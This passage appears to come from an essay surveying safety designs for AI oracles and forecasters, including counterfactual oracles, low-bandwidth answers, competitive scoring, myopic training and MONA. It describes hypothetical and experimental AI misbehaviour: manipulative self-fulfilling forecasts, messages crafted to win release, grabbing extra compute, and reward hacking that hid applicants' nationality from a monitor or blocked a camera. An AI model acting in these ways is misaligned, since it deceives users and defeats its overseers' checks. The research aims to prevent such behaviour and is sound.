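If Emily believes her eyes, each of the ten children has a 50% chance of coming out, and her expected penalty is 2.5. Konek and Levinstein's method keeps those chances at 50% when evaluating the bribed beliefs. Denying that the visible child is there adds a penalty of 1, and being certain that all ten will come out adds an expected 0.5 for each. The total is 6, so Emily should prefer the beliefs she has.

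If she takes the bribe and all ten children come out, her penalty is 1. If the children had behaved the same way but she had also believed that the first child was there, her penalty would have been 0. So by her own standards, different beliefs would be more accurate than hers. Konek and Levinstein say that this makes her epistemically irrational, even though taking the bribe was the best act for someone who wanted only accuracy.

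Their method of holding the world fixed removes the reward for exaggeration, but it doesn't help Bob choose between self-fulfilling beliefs. Whatever his level of confidence, it still matches his chance of success, so every level is rational. In the terms used for forecasts, each level is a fixed point.

The first of three objections Konek and Levinstein consider is that their account tells people which states of belief are good to be in, but not what to do. They reply that it still guides action loosely, since a rational person would perform only acts that lead to a rational state. For Emily, this means believing what she sees.

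Another objection, which Konek and Levinstein credit to Jennifer Carr, is that their account sometimes requires people to be less accurate than they could have been. If Emily believes her eyes, she knows that her penalty will be 2.5 and that it could have been 1. It seems odd to defend rules of belief as a means to accuracy and then turn down the more accurate option. Konek and Levinstein reply with an analogy about birthday presents. One way to give your partner a present she wants is to buy her socks and give her a pill that makes her want socks. Another is to pay attention to what she wants and buy that. The pill may work more often, but a good present should fit the person, and accuracy should likewise come from fitting one's beliefs to the world.

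Third, there may be no rational belief to hold. Suppose Alice's boss will certainly promote her if she is less than 50% confident of being promoted, and certainly won't otherwise. Whatever she believes, she should think a different belief would be more accurate. Konek and Levinstein accept this result and argue that practical choices can also lack a rational option. In their example, two buttons pay out money, but a sensor detects which one a person prefers and always makes that one pay less.

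Some philosophers reject the approach. *Counterfactualism Handout* defends a view that conflicts with the norm of believing what is in fact likely given one's evidence. The view is closely related to Barnett's proposal that people may assert what would be likely enough to be true if they asserted it. In the example of the founder's startup, if an oracle announced that success was certain, or that failure was, the announced outcome would become 95% likely. If 95% is likely enough, Barnett's proposal seems to permit the oracle to assert either outcome.

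The replies to the objections are fairly convincing as an account of rational belief, but they don't show that an agent that wants accurate beliefs is safe. Konek and Levinstein say that if accuracy is all Emily wants, taking the bribe is the best thing for her to do. They add that you can judge any action by the accuracy it produces, including building the Large Hadron Collider or reading your sister's diary. If you cared only about accuracy and the diary would make your beliefs more accurate, you should read it.

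An AI could apply Konek and Levinstein's standard perfectly when it evaluates its beliefs and still manipulate people to improve those beliefs. To prevent this, its designers would have to make whatever determines its actions treat the world as fixed too. Some proposed oracle designs attempt this.

### Where epistemic goals are safer

One advantage of the goal of settling one question over many goals of changing the world is that it needs no upkeep once achieved. A system that proves the Riemann hypothesis doesn't have to maintain the proof, whereas a system that has to keep a city free of crime will have work to do for as long as the city exists, and will always have a use for more cameras. As the examples of endless checking showed, this advantage can disappear if the system never regards its answer as certain enough, but a small penalty on further work would restore it.

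Another advantage is that people can inspect an answer before they act on it. Engineers can examine an AI's bridge design for a year before anyone pours concrete, but if the AI builds the bridge itself, some of the consequences come before the inspection.

But checking an answer doesn't check how the system found it. The proof checker Lean would accept a valid proof whether the system found it on stolen or rented computers. Checking that a forecast was correct also can't show whether the forecast helped to cause the event.

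A system that only wants to know something can still have a reason to interfere with it. Suppose a system wants to know by tonight whether a company will still be in business on Friday. It could study the accounts and remain uncertain, or it could empty the company's bank accounts and become nearly certain that the answer is no. Its belief would be true and well supported by evidence. Similarly, the easiest way to know where someone will be tomorrow is to lock them in a room. This problem doesn't arise for the Riemann hypothesis, because no action can change whether it is true.

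Epistemic goals also usually leave out the people affected, while a goal of changing the world can include them. If the goal is to keep a patient alive, any plan that kills the patient fails. A system whose only goal is to prove a theorem has no similar reason to care about anyone whose help it doesn't need. Giving it such a reason means adding a goal about the world, such as leaving other people's property alone.

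The size of a goal matters more than whether it is about knowing something or changing the world. Repainting a fence takes little more than a tin of paint and an afternoon, while finding the position of every grain of sand on Earth could use an enormous number of sensors. Wanting to know is safer when the question is narrow, nobody can change the answer, and the system gives some weight to how its search affects other people. Without that weight, a narrow question gives only partial protection, because it can still be hard enough that more resources would help answer it.

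### Musk's curious AI

Elon Musk, whose company develops the AI model Grok, has argued for about the broadest possible epistemic goal. In early 2026, The News International's *Why Elon Musk believes guardrails or kill switches won’t save humanity* reported on a widely shared video in which he says his intuition suggests "maximally curious AI is the safest AI". He reasons that an AI trying to understand the universe would find humans more interesting than gas, dust or asteroids, so it would preserve human civilisation and help it grow. In January 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Breaks His Silence on the Terminator Style Threats*, he described Grok's goals as eternal curiosity about the deeper truth and an appreciation of beauty.

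Musk also warns against teaching an AI to lie, which is a separate idea and easier to defend. People can oversee a system much better if it truthfully reports what it has found and how. But an AI that seeks the truth won't necessarily tell it. It might lie to a laboratory's staff to get access to their data.

The claim about curiosity has some merit. Living people, their languages and their history are hard-to-replace evidence about the universe, so a system that wanted to understand everything would have a reason not to destroy them carelessly. The Riemann machine has no such reason, because humans are not evidence about the zeros of the zeta function. But broad curiosity has no natural end, so it lacks one of the main advantages of a single question. The system would always have something else to find out and a use for more telescopes and computers.

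A system that wants to learn would spare a city only if it found people more interesting than anything else it could make from the same matter, and still did after studying them for centuries. Finding them more interesting than asteroids would not be enough. Suppose the system gives a city an interest of 100 and the same mass of asteroid an interest of 1, but could turn either into a computer that would teach it things worth 200. It would use the asteroids first, and once they ran out it would have a reason to take the city too.

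Being interesting doesn't guarantee good treatment, either. Biologists find fruit flies very interesting, and they breed, mutate and dissect them. An AI curious about people might keep a few thousand of them under controlled conditions, since experiments are often more informative than observation. Musk's argument works only if the AI values people's freedom and welfare, and curiosity alone wouldn't make it do so.

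Other critics doubt that Musk has a coherent position. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* (February 2026), the blogger thezvi calls Musk's ideas about how to set goals for AI confused at best, and says Musk doesn't seem very concerned about whether humans survive, as long as the AIs are conscious and intelligent. If that reading is accurate, his proposal is not mainly meant to keep people safe.

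In August 2026, Musk told the staff of Cursor, a coding company he had bought, that humanity will not be able to control AI. According to Știrile ProTV's *Elon Musk, predicție sumbră despre inteligența artificială*, he said that his company therefore needs to build technology that provides that control automatically, before its rivals do. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, calls Musk's reason for wanting to build powerful AI first completely incomprehensible. Musk's prediction also makes the argument about curiosity riskier to rely on. If people can't control such a system, they won't be able to correct it should his intuition about curious machines turn out to be wrong.

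## Scoring answers as if nobody had read them

An answer that nobody reads can't frighten depositors or encourage investors, so an oracle gains nothing by exaggerating it. But hiding every answer would make the oracle useless. A counterfactual objective scores each answer by what would happen if nobody read it, while still letting people read most answers.

### How the counterfactual oracle works

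The best-known design of this kind is the counterfactual oracle, which Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed in 2017. Each question goes through four steps:

1. The oracle produces an answer, which nobody can see yet.
2. A random draw determines whether the answer stays hidden for good. The probability of this is small, and such a case is an erasure event.
3. After an erasure event, an automated system waits for the outcome, compares it with the answer and rewards the oracle.
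4. If there is no erasure event, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then read the answer.

The oracle's reward is therefore

R′ = I_E × R

where R is the ordinary score and I_E is 1 in an erasure event and 0 otherwise. The expected reward is the probability of erasure times the expected score in an erasure event. The answer doesn't affect the random draw, so the oracle does best with whatever answer has the highest expected score when nobody reads it. Under a proper scoring rule, that answer is the expected outcome given that nobody reads it.

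In the startup example, Heitzig assumes a 40% chance of success if the oracle gives no answer. The table compares the expected squared-error penalties when investors have read the forecast and when they haven't.

| Announced chance | Penalty if investors read it | Penalty if nobody reads it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| 40% | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 100% | 0.05 | 0.60 |

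The counterfactual oracle does best by announcing 40%, the true chance when nobody reads the answer, rather than 0% or 100%. That chance stays at 40% whatever the oracle announces, so it has no self-fulfilling answers to choose between. If only one answer in 100 leads to an erasure event, the expected differences in reward between answers are a hundredth as large, but 40% is still the best answer.

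Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to explain why the oracle never has both a reason to influence the world and a way to do so. When people read the answer, the reward is always zero, so nothing in the world affects it. When the automated system grades the answer, the state of the world does affect the reward, but the answer can't affect the world because nobody has read it.

A message that would persuade people to release the oracle also earns it nothing, because the oracle has already received its reward of zero by the time anyone reads the message. The method works only if the oracle can't manipulate the grading system.

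*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* describes the oracle in machine-learning terms, as a system that keeps learning while people use it, but only from a random sample of its answers. The sample has to be unpredictable, because an oracle that knew which answers would be graded would have no reason to be accurate in the others, which are the ones people read. The post also warns that a hostile government or AI might control the grading by the time the outcome is known. An oracle that foresaw this could give whatever answer the new graders would reward.

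### Two worlds in one diagram

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) draws the counterfactual oracle as a twin network, a diagram containing two versions of the same world. In the actual version, an arrow runs from the oracle's answer to the state of the world, because people read the answer and react. The counterfactual version has the same background conditions but no such arrow. The oracle's reward depends on its answer and on the counterfactual state.

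No chain of arrows leads from the actual state of the world to the reward, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the actual world. The counterfactual state does affect the reward, but the answer does not affect that state. The oracle can improve its reward only by choosing an answer that fits the counterfactual world better.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) proposes a variant in which erasure happens only inside the system's planning model, where people always see a blank screen. The system works out which answer would best predict what happens in that model, then shows it to people in the real world, so the operators never lose an answer to erasure.

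The system has to predict how people would react to a blank screen, which is difficult because real people never see one. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's design, random erasures supply examples of this reaction. Holtman suggests that a more sophisticated system could learn from occasions when people received the answer to an unrelated question, which told them no more about the present question than a blank screen would. This is reasonable if the earlier answer really was unrelated, but an answer about interest rates, for example, might still affect what investors do about a startup.

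### Choosing from a short list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, restricts what the oracle can output. The operators write a list of permitted answers and leave out anything that might lead to the oracle's release. The shortest useful list is "yes" and "no". For longer answers, the operators could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only answers shorter than that.

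People read every answer from this oracle, and its reward depends on what happens afterwards. Suppose the list names the companies on a stock exchange and the question is which stock will do best next week. If there are n companies and the chosen stock ranks rth, the reward can be (n − r)/(n − 1), which is 1 for the best stock and 0 for the worst.

A short list makes manipulation by clever wording much harder, but it doesn't prevent self-fulfilling answers. Suppose the founder's investors treat "yes" as a forecast of 100% and "no" as a forecast of 0%, and the startup has a 95% chance of success after "yes" and a 5% chance after "no". The oracle's answer then largely decides whether the company survives, and either answer is right 95% of the time. Designers could combine the two methods by hiding and grading a random sample of short answers.

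Splitting a long answter between several oracles can undo the protection. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine a question with 1,024 possible answers, so an answer takes 10 bits, but the operators trust messages of only 5 bits. Two oracles could each supply half of the answer. But if the operators can't grade the first half until they have the second, the oracles could each contribute half of a dangerous message that gets both of them released. To prevent this, the operators have to grade the first oracle and shut it down before they start the second.

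### An answer about another world

Once investors read the counterfactual oracle's forecast of 40%, the startup's chance of success falls to about 31%. Heitzig objects that the forecast therefore describes the wrong world. The founder asked in order to read the answer, so the assumption that nobody reads it was never true. In *Contest*, a post offering $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle, Armstrong (2019) had already conceded that the answer is "about another world, that we don't inhabit".

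Armstrong and O'Rourke's experiment shows the same gap. They trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies, which would earn 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0 if nobody read the forecasts. The network learned only from erasure events, and its error fell to zero in those cases but not when the forecasts were public. For the most profitable company, the correct counterfactual forecast is 25, but publishing it raises the profit to 32.5. More training wouldn't help, because the forecast is already perfect for the erasure events, the only cases in which the network is scored.

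The founder can't easily correct the forecast herself, because telling her investors the new figure would change the chance again. She would be back to choosing between the fixed points of 10%, 80% and 90%.

How much this matters depends on why someone asks. Holtman points out that when people ask an oracle about future risks, they want to use its predictions to keep those risks from coming true. Engineers who ask whether a dam will fail want to know what will happen if nobody acts, so that they can decide whether to repair it. A forecast that assumes nobody reads it is close to what they need. It is less useful to a founder deciding whether to leave her job, because she needs to know her chance of success after everyone has reacted to the forecast.

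The counterfactual oracle still influences the world. In this example, its honest answer lowers the startup's chance of success by nine percentage points. But the oracle doesn't benefit from the drop and didn't choose the answer to cause it, so it has no reason to look for wording that would make the effect larger.

### Reporting a set of probabilities

In Heitzig's alternative, the oracle reports a set of probabilities. A rule fixed in advance determines the set, so the oracle has nothing to choose.

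A rule that the real chance must lie in the set after people read it would be too weak. The set containing only 10% meets this requirement, and so does the set containing only 90%, so the oracle could still choose between them. The range from 0% to 100% also meets it, but gives the founder no information.

Heitzig's stricter rule requires the set to contain exactly the probabilities that could result if readers treated any part of it as the whole answer and acted on it. That part can be empty, which is equivalent to receiving no answer, so the set always includes the 40% baseline. The oracle reports the smallest set that meets these conditions.

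The set is built up from the baseline of 40%. If people act on 40%, the chance becomes 31%, so 31% goes into the set. If they act on 31% alone, the chance is 23%. If they act on both 31% and 40%, it is 27%, because Heitzig assumes that a spread of values unsettles the founder and pulls the chance back towards 40%. Repeating this eventually gives all the values from 10% to about 26%, plus some isolated values up to 40%. The set leaves out 80% and 90%, because reactions that start from 40% drift down towards 10%.

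A second version of the rule requires the set to include every self-fulfilling answer as well as the baseline, so it favors none of them. For the startup, this gives the range from 10% to 90%. If the oracle announces this range, the real chance is about 41%, so the answer has hardly any effect but also gives very little information.

The first version is more informative, but its answer is awkward to report and depends heavily on the baseline. Heitzig also considers allowing only unbroken intervals. If a higher forecast never lowers the real chance, and a range never causes a more extreme reaction than the individual values in it would, the answer runs from the baseline to the fixed point that people would reach by asking repeatedly. For a founder who met these conditions, it would run from 10%, the counterfactual oracle's answer, to 40%, a self-fulfilling one.

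The designers still have to choose between these versions, but they do so before anyone asks a question. Heitzig therefore suggests the rule as a tie-breaker for the Scientist AI programme, which aims to build predictors without goals of their own.

A harder problem is that the rule needs an estimate of how people would react to many answers they will never see, and only the outcome of the answer the oracle gives can correct that estimate. An error in the baseline can change the result completely. If the oracle put it at 82% instead of 40%, the interval would run from 82% to 90%. A system that could skew the estimate would regain much of the influence the rule was supposed to remove. To check the estimate, the operators would need cases in which the oracle gave no answer, which erasure events provide.

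### Grading hidden answers

A counterfactual oracle can learn only if an erasure event is followed by an outcome that a machine can grade. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is useful only if doctors still test the treatment when the answer stays hidden. If they would drop the treatment without a favourable forecast, there is no result to compare the answer with.

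Some outcomes also come too late to be useful for scoring. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues consider the question of how to secure a healthy climate 100 years from now. Grading one answer would take a century, and following bad advice in the meantime could do great damage. As an alternative, they describe debate, in which two systems argue for different proposals and a person rewards the more convincing one. This is quick, but the reward again depends on a reader whom the systems can influence.

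Operators can sometimes replace a question that is hard to grade with an easier one. In an example from Armstrong's post, they must decide which of a million AI safety projects to fund. They commit to funding two randomly chosen teams for a year if the oracle's answer stays hidden, and to judging afterwards which did better. They ask the oracle which team would most consistently beat a randomly chosen rival. The oracle gets a definite grade, but for predicting the operators' later judgement.

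Erasure events also make learning slow. If one answer in 100 stays hidden and the oracle needs 10,000 graded answers, it has to answer a million questions. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, add that operators who lose an important answer will be tempted to ask again in different words. If they then read a similar answer, they react to it, and the hidden answer is graded on events that the oracle's forecast has influenced.

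An oracle with no reason to manipulate anyone can still pass on a dangerous message. One commenter who entered Armstrong's contest proposed asking the oracle to predict the most useful message its users would want to send back from a week in the future, but warned against relaying messages from further ahead. If a hostile AI took over in the future the oracle was predicting, an accurate prediction would be whatever that AI chose to write. The commenter thought all counterfactual oracles with long answers shared this weakness. Limiting the oracle to a short list of answers reduces the risk but rules out some of the most useful questions.

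### Oracles that read each other's audiences

Hiding one oracle's answer doesn't help much if people immediately consult another oracle. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn operators not to consult a second one. Holtman's variant has the same problem if the people in the planning model respond to a blank screen by asking elsewhere.

Suppose the founder's investors have two counterfactual oracles and read the second one's forecast whenever the first one's is hidden, and vice versa. If the second oracle forecasts 40%, the startup's chance in the first oracle's graded cases is 31%, so the first oracle learns to forecast 31%. The second then learns to forecast 23%, and both forecasts drift down towards 10%, as a single oracle's did when people read them. The two oracles arrive at a self-fulfilling forecast even though neither is ever graded on an answer that anyone has read.

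Rubi and Johannes describe the same process with two AI companies whose oracles both forecast semiconductor prices. A commenter on the machine-learning account of the design suggests fixing this by having all the oracles use the same random draw. Their answers would then stay hidden at the same time, and both startup forecasts would return to 40%. Two operators could easily arrange this, but it would be much harder for hundreds of rival investment firms, each with its own oracle and a reason to keep its existence secret.

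### Making forecasters compete

Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* lets people read every forecast and changes how forecasters earn their scores. A decision-maker lists the available actions and asks two or more forecasters what would happen after each one. The decision-maker then takes an action and grades only the forecasts for that action. Each forecaster's final score is its ordinary score minus the average score of its rivals.

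In the earlier example of two actions with a 50% and a 25% chance of success, a single forecaster gained by announcing 20% for the better one. Now suppose there are two forecasters, and the decision-maker believes the more favourable forecast for each action. If one announces 20% for the better action and the other announces 50%, the decision-maker still takes the better action. The expected penalties are 0.34 and 0.25, so the dishonest forecaster scores −0.09 and the honest one scores +0.09.

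If both forecasters announce 20% for the better action and forecast the worse one honestly, the decision-maker takes the worse action and both score zero. Either could then gain 0.09 by switching to an honest forecast for the better action. If one forecaster instead exaggerates the chance for the worse action to 60%, the decision-maker takes that action, and the forecaster loses about 0.12 to an honest rival.

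Hudson proves that this holds generally when all the forecasters know the true probabilities. In any equilibrium, where no forecaster can do better by changing only its own forecasts, the decision-maker takes the best action and every forecast for that action is honest. The designers don't need to specify which outcomes are good, since the decision-maker's preferences affect only the choice of action. Hudson also proves that, among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum ones can achieve this. A developer who wants this kind of honesty therefore has to deliberately make the forecasters compete.

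Hudson tested the method in a small simulation with eight actions and eight possible outcomes. Without competition, the models became very accurate about the actions they steered the decision-maker towards. Their accuracy across all actions rose at first but then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With competition, both accuracy and results kept improving. Competition also trained manipulation out of models that had already learned it, and one version worked faster than removing the reward for influencing the choice. The test is a fair check on the theory, but its actions and outcomes were far simpler than real ones.

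Unlike the counterfactual oracle, these forecasters predict what will happen after someone has acted on their advice. Heitzig's objection doesn't apply as long as the list of actions covers everything readers might do differently. Hudson gives the example of a professor who asks about restaurants but not about dishes. A forecaster could predict that the professor won't enjoy a certain restaurant, and he might then order something cheap there and not enjoy it. A longer list helps, and the decision-maker can search it by repeatedly comparing one half with the other, so 1,000 actions take about 10 comparisons. The founder could list her own options, but she couldn't list every way her investors' confidence might change.

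The basic method gives forecasters little reason to be accurate about actions that the decision-maker doesn't take, although a rival can exploit a very large error. The theory also assumes that the forecasters all have the same information. A forecaster that knows more than its rivals about an action can expect to gain if the decision-maker takes it, so it may again have a reason to influence the choice.

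### The continuing use for computing power

These methods change how an oracle benefits from its readers, but a more accurate answer still earns a better score. If more computing would make the answer more accurate, it would also improve the oracle's score.

Counterfactual grading blocks one way for an oracle to get more computing power. An oracle that can only output text might ask for more machines in its answer, but people would read the request only after the oracle had received its reward of zero. But an oracle with an internet connection could rent or steal servers before it answered. It wouldn't yet know whether its answer would stay hidden, so the extra computing power would raise its expected reward.

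If 1% of answers stay hidden, any improvement in accuracy adds only a hundredth as much to the expected reward. This smaller gain matters only if the system is penalized for computing. In the earlier proof-search example, the system used 66 units of computing when the penalty was 0.0001 per unit. If it were rewarded for a proof only 1% of the time but penalized every time, it would stop at 22.

For a question like the Riemann hypothesis, counterfactual grading hardly changes the search, since a proof checker can grade a hidden proof as easily as a public one. Competition could even make matters worse if scoring is zero-sum, because a forecaster then gains when its rivals become less accurate. That gives it a reason to take their computers as well as acquire its own.

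## Objectives that look no further than the next answer

A myopic objective counts only the present answer or step. *Open Problems with Myopia*, a post on whether such objectives could make AI safe, focuses on agents that give all later rewards a weight of zero. In theory, such an agent never accepts a worse result now to make its later tasks easier.

### Two questions about one company

Suppose an investor asks an oracle on Monday how likely a company is to get a patent. The chance is 30%, and no forecast can change it. But if the forecast is 50% or higher, the investor lends the company money. On Tuesday she asks how likely the company is to survive the year. The chance is 50% without the loan and 90% with it. The table shows the oracle's expected squared-error penalties if it answers honestly on Tuesday.

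| Monday's forecast | Monday's penalty | Tuesday's penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.34 |

An oracle whose objective is total accuracy announces 50% on Monday. The false forecast raises Monday's penalty by 0.04 but lowers Tuesday's by 0.16, because the company's future is easier to predict once it has the loan. A myopic oracle considers only Monday's penalty, which is 0.21 for announcing 30% and 0.25 for announcing 50%, so it announces 30%.

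Giving later questions less weight may not be enough. In this example, the false forecast lowers the total weighted penalty whenever Tuesday's penalty has more than a quarter of the weight of Monday's. If the forecast made 1,000 later questions easier by the same amount, it would lower the total at any weight above one in 4,000. To remove the incentive however many questions follow, later questions must have a weight of zero.

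### Reward, goal and reasoning

The word "myopic" can describe the reward a system gets in training, the goal it learns or the way it reasons. Designers have the most control over the reward. They can score each answer separately and give it no credit for what happens on later questions.

A myopic reward doesn't guarantee a myopic goal. If no answer in training ever affects a later question, a system that wants to be accurate over its whole lifetime gives the same answers as one that cares only about the present question, so the reward can't favour either. The two would differ only once their answers began to affect later questions, for example because an investor acted on their forecasts. *Open Problems with Myopia* distinguishes myopic training from myopic cognition in this way, and adds that nobody yet knows precisely what myopic cognition is.

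*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) found that training can produce a system that wants reward. How far ahead such a system looks for reward also matters. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that a system seeking reward for a single action may be less likely to take over than one seeking it over a whole episode, though both would typically behave alike. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI agents, defines an episode as one complete attempt at a task, ending in success, failure or a time-out.

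An agent with a myopic goal might still reason its way to far-sighted behaviour. In an example from *Open Problems with Myopia*, pressing a button gains an agent 1 point in this episode but loses it 10 points in the next. A myopic agent should press it. But the agent may think that its predecessor in the last episode reasoned exactly as it does. If it presses the button, its predecessor probably did too, which leaves it with 1 − 10 = −9 points. If it refrains, its predecessor probably also refrained, which leaves it with 0. The agent therefore refrains, although this can't change what its predecessor did.

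Uncertainty can have a similar effect. Suppose pressing the button takes 10 points from the agent in every episode after the thousandth. An agent that assigns more than a 10% chance to already being in one of those episodes will not press it, to protect its score in the current episode.

*Non-myopia stories* replies that myopic training works against this kind of reasoning whenever it lowers short-term reward. This is reassuring about behaviour that appears during training, but training can't correct a system that starts to reason this way only after training ends.

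### How selection can undo myopic training

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether learners trained one step at a time would still exploit their influence on later steps. They built very simple tasks in which a learner could do better either by solving the current problem or by changing the problems it would face next.

In one task, a program repeatedly predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best guess for both is 0. But if the program guesses more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly 0 in the next round. The program accepts an extra expected penalty of at least 0.25 now to make a later prediction easier, much like the oracle that exaggerates on Monday.

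The other task is a prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its reward by half a point in the current round and raises it by a full point in the next. A learner that always cooperates gets 0 points per round, and one that always defects gets −½. A myopic learner should still defect, because defecting always gives the higher reward in the current round.

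Ordinary myopic learners almost always behaved as intended in both tasks. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often sacrificed present performance for later gains, although each learner was still trained myopically.

Krueger and colleagues give two explanations. If selection happens only every few rounds, learners that cooperated early in the interval have already benefited by the time the program compares them. The second explanation covers why learners also cooperated when selection happened after every round. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so it tends to have a higher score, and the program copies it. The button agent refrained because of the same kind of correlation, but these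 learners don't have to reason.

The correlation can also mislead a single learner. Krueger and colleagues tested Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action, with zero weight on later rewards. In three of five runs, the learner kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. It mostly saw cooperation follow cooperation and defection follow defection, so it estimated about the same value for both moves.

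They also simulated a news recommender whose choices affected users' interests and determined which users stayed. With population-based training, it became accurate sooner, but users' interests changed faster and further. They also tested a remedy that moves learners between copies of the environment, so that each learner's sacrifices benefit another learner. It worked well in the two simple tasks but not in the recommender.

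The same thing could happen to the investor's oracle. If its developers score every answer separately in training but then keep whichever version has the lowest weekly penalty, they will prefer the version that announces 50% on Monday.

### Approval in place of foresight

A purely myopic system is of little use for tasks in which early steps pay off only later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to train one for such tasks. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. It is a form of reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding what it does. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives each step credit for the rewards that follow it. Under MONA, the reward for a step is

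reward = immediate reward + approval

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the step will help later on. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the step actually leads to.

MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, in which a system combines steps that wouldn't work separately to get a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. Farquhar and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to prove that an ordinary agent has an incentive to control all later states and rewards, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the immediate state, reward and approval. The MONA agent therefore still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the present step.

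They compared the methods in three environments. In the first, a language model writes test cases for a programming problem and then writes a program to pass them. The reward for the tests depends on whether they are correct, not on whether they are thorough. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write one trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting lists, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA model's program sorted the list. The MONA model got a lower reward in training but did better on thorough tests that neither model had seen.

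In the second environment, the model summarises a loan application and then accepts or rejects it based on its summary, while a monitor penalises any mention of nationality in the summary. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that the applicant's finances indicated the rewarded decision 70% of the time and nationality indicated it every time. With 1 point for the rewarded decision and −1 otherwise, the best possible average without using nationality is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The MONA model scored about that. The ordinary model scored higher, although the monitor hardly ever penalised it.

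The ordinary model had hidden the nationality in the tone of its summaries. For one applicant whose income barely exceeded their expenses, it mentioned a very low debt-to-income ratio when the application said "Welsh" and very little disposable income when the application said "English". When the researchers swapped only the nationalities, the ordinary model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's did not. The monitor doesn't seem to have caused the hiding, because the ordinary model still hid the nationality in a run where the researchers accidentally rewarded mentioning it.

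The third environment is a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent gets a point for each box it pushes into the hole, but the episode ends when the camera sees a box go in. The designers want the agent to push in one box, but it can get a second point by blocking the camera first. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the released results for one version of this task. The ordinary agent cheated in 91.5% of cases and did as intended in 7.7%, while the MONA agent never cheated and did as intended in 99.9%. Training with MONA also eliminated cheating in an agent that always cheated at first.

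These results are good evidence that MONA removes the incentive it targets. They come from tasks designed to bring out cheating, and the two language-model tasks had only two steps. Farquhar and colleagues also note that a myopic agent could still stumble on a hack that takes many steps if each step looked good by itself.

### What approval can supply

MONA depends on keeping actual outcomes out of the approval. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried approving each summary by how well a separate, fixed model decided after reading it. The trained model learned to write summaries whose tone swayed the other model, and nationality affected the decisions again. Asking a prediction market to estimate a step's value could fail similarly, because traders might notice a hidden trick and correctly predict that it would work.

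Ignoring outcomes limits what the system can learn. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that baffled top players and turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have had great difficulty finding it, because an overseer wouldn't have approved of it. But a system trained with MONA can still surpass its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the system does at least as well as an expert if approval correctly reflects how well that expert would do from each position, and that it is optimal if approval is ideal. They advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, which they thought posed limited risks, but today's systems are far more capable.

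Good approval is also hard to automate. Heath replaced the perfect approval in the camera task with models trained to recognise good and bad behaviour. The best version never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath warns that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. Training also lasted only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so this result is weak evidence of how well learned approval could eventually work.

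The overseer's judgement is another weak point. *Open Problems with Myopia* considers an AI that plans to write a novel full of pro-AI propaganda. An overseer who reads the novel may be persuaded by it, but one who doesn't will find it harder to judge the consequences of publishing it.

Forecasts about the distant future are also difficult, because a system that cares only about rewards soon after it answers has no reason to be accurate about next year. Redwood Research's *Recursive forecasting* proposes asking the system to predict its own next forecast, and grading only the last forecast in the chain against the actual outcome. Suppose that in January, the system expects its February forecast to be either 10% or 50%, with equal probability. Under the squared-error rule, its best January answer is the average, 30%. If the February forecast will be honest, 30% is also the best estimate of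 the true chance available in January. But if people read the January forecast, it could influence the February one.

### Forecasts that come true at once

A myopic objective does not stop an answer from improving its own score. When the founder's oracle exaggerates, it gains only on the present answer, so a myopic oracle exaggerates just as much as a far-sighted one. It can also still choose among several self-fulfilling answers. But a myopic objective does remove the incentive to steer people towards easier questions later, or to make the questioner more predictable over time.

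An objective that covers only the present answer can still extend past the present day. The startup may take a year to succeed or fail, so an oracle that cares about the grade on today's answer cares about what happens during that year. The designers could instead have an overseer grade the forecast today on the quality of its reasoning, as in MONA. Whether the startup succeeds then can't affect the oracle's reward, so the oracle gains nothing by influencing it. But if the overseer believes the chance is 60% when the evidence supports 40%, the oracle may get the best grade by announcing 60%. Grading only erased answers avoids this problem because it uses real outcomes, and designers could combine it with a myopic objective.

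### When one answer takes weeks

Hard questions can require long searches. If a system has 10 days to find a proof and its reward counts only that proof, its objective is myopic because it ignores later questions, but the objective still covers all 10 days. Getting more computers on the first day can therefore help the system find the proof. The myopic objective does not limit this, though a budget or a deadline may.

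The designers could treat each day as a separate step. Suppose, as before, that one computer has a 10% chance of finding the proof each day, and that getting more computers takes the whole first day. If the reward included no approval, the system would search every day and never get another computer, since only searching can produce a proof that day. Under MONA, suppose the approval is the overseer's estimate of the chance of finding the proof in the remaining nine days.

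| First day | Actual chance of a proof in 10 days | Immediate reward + approval |
|---|---|---|
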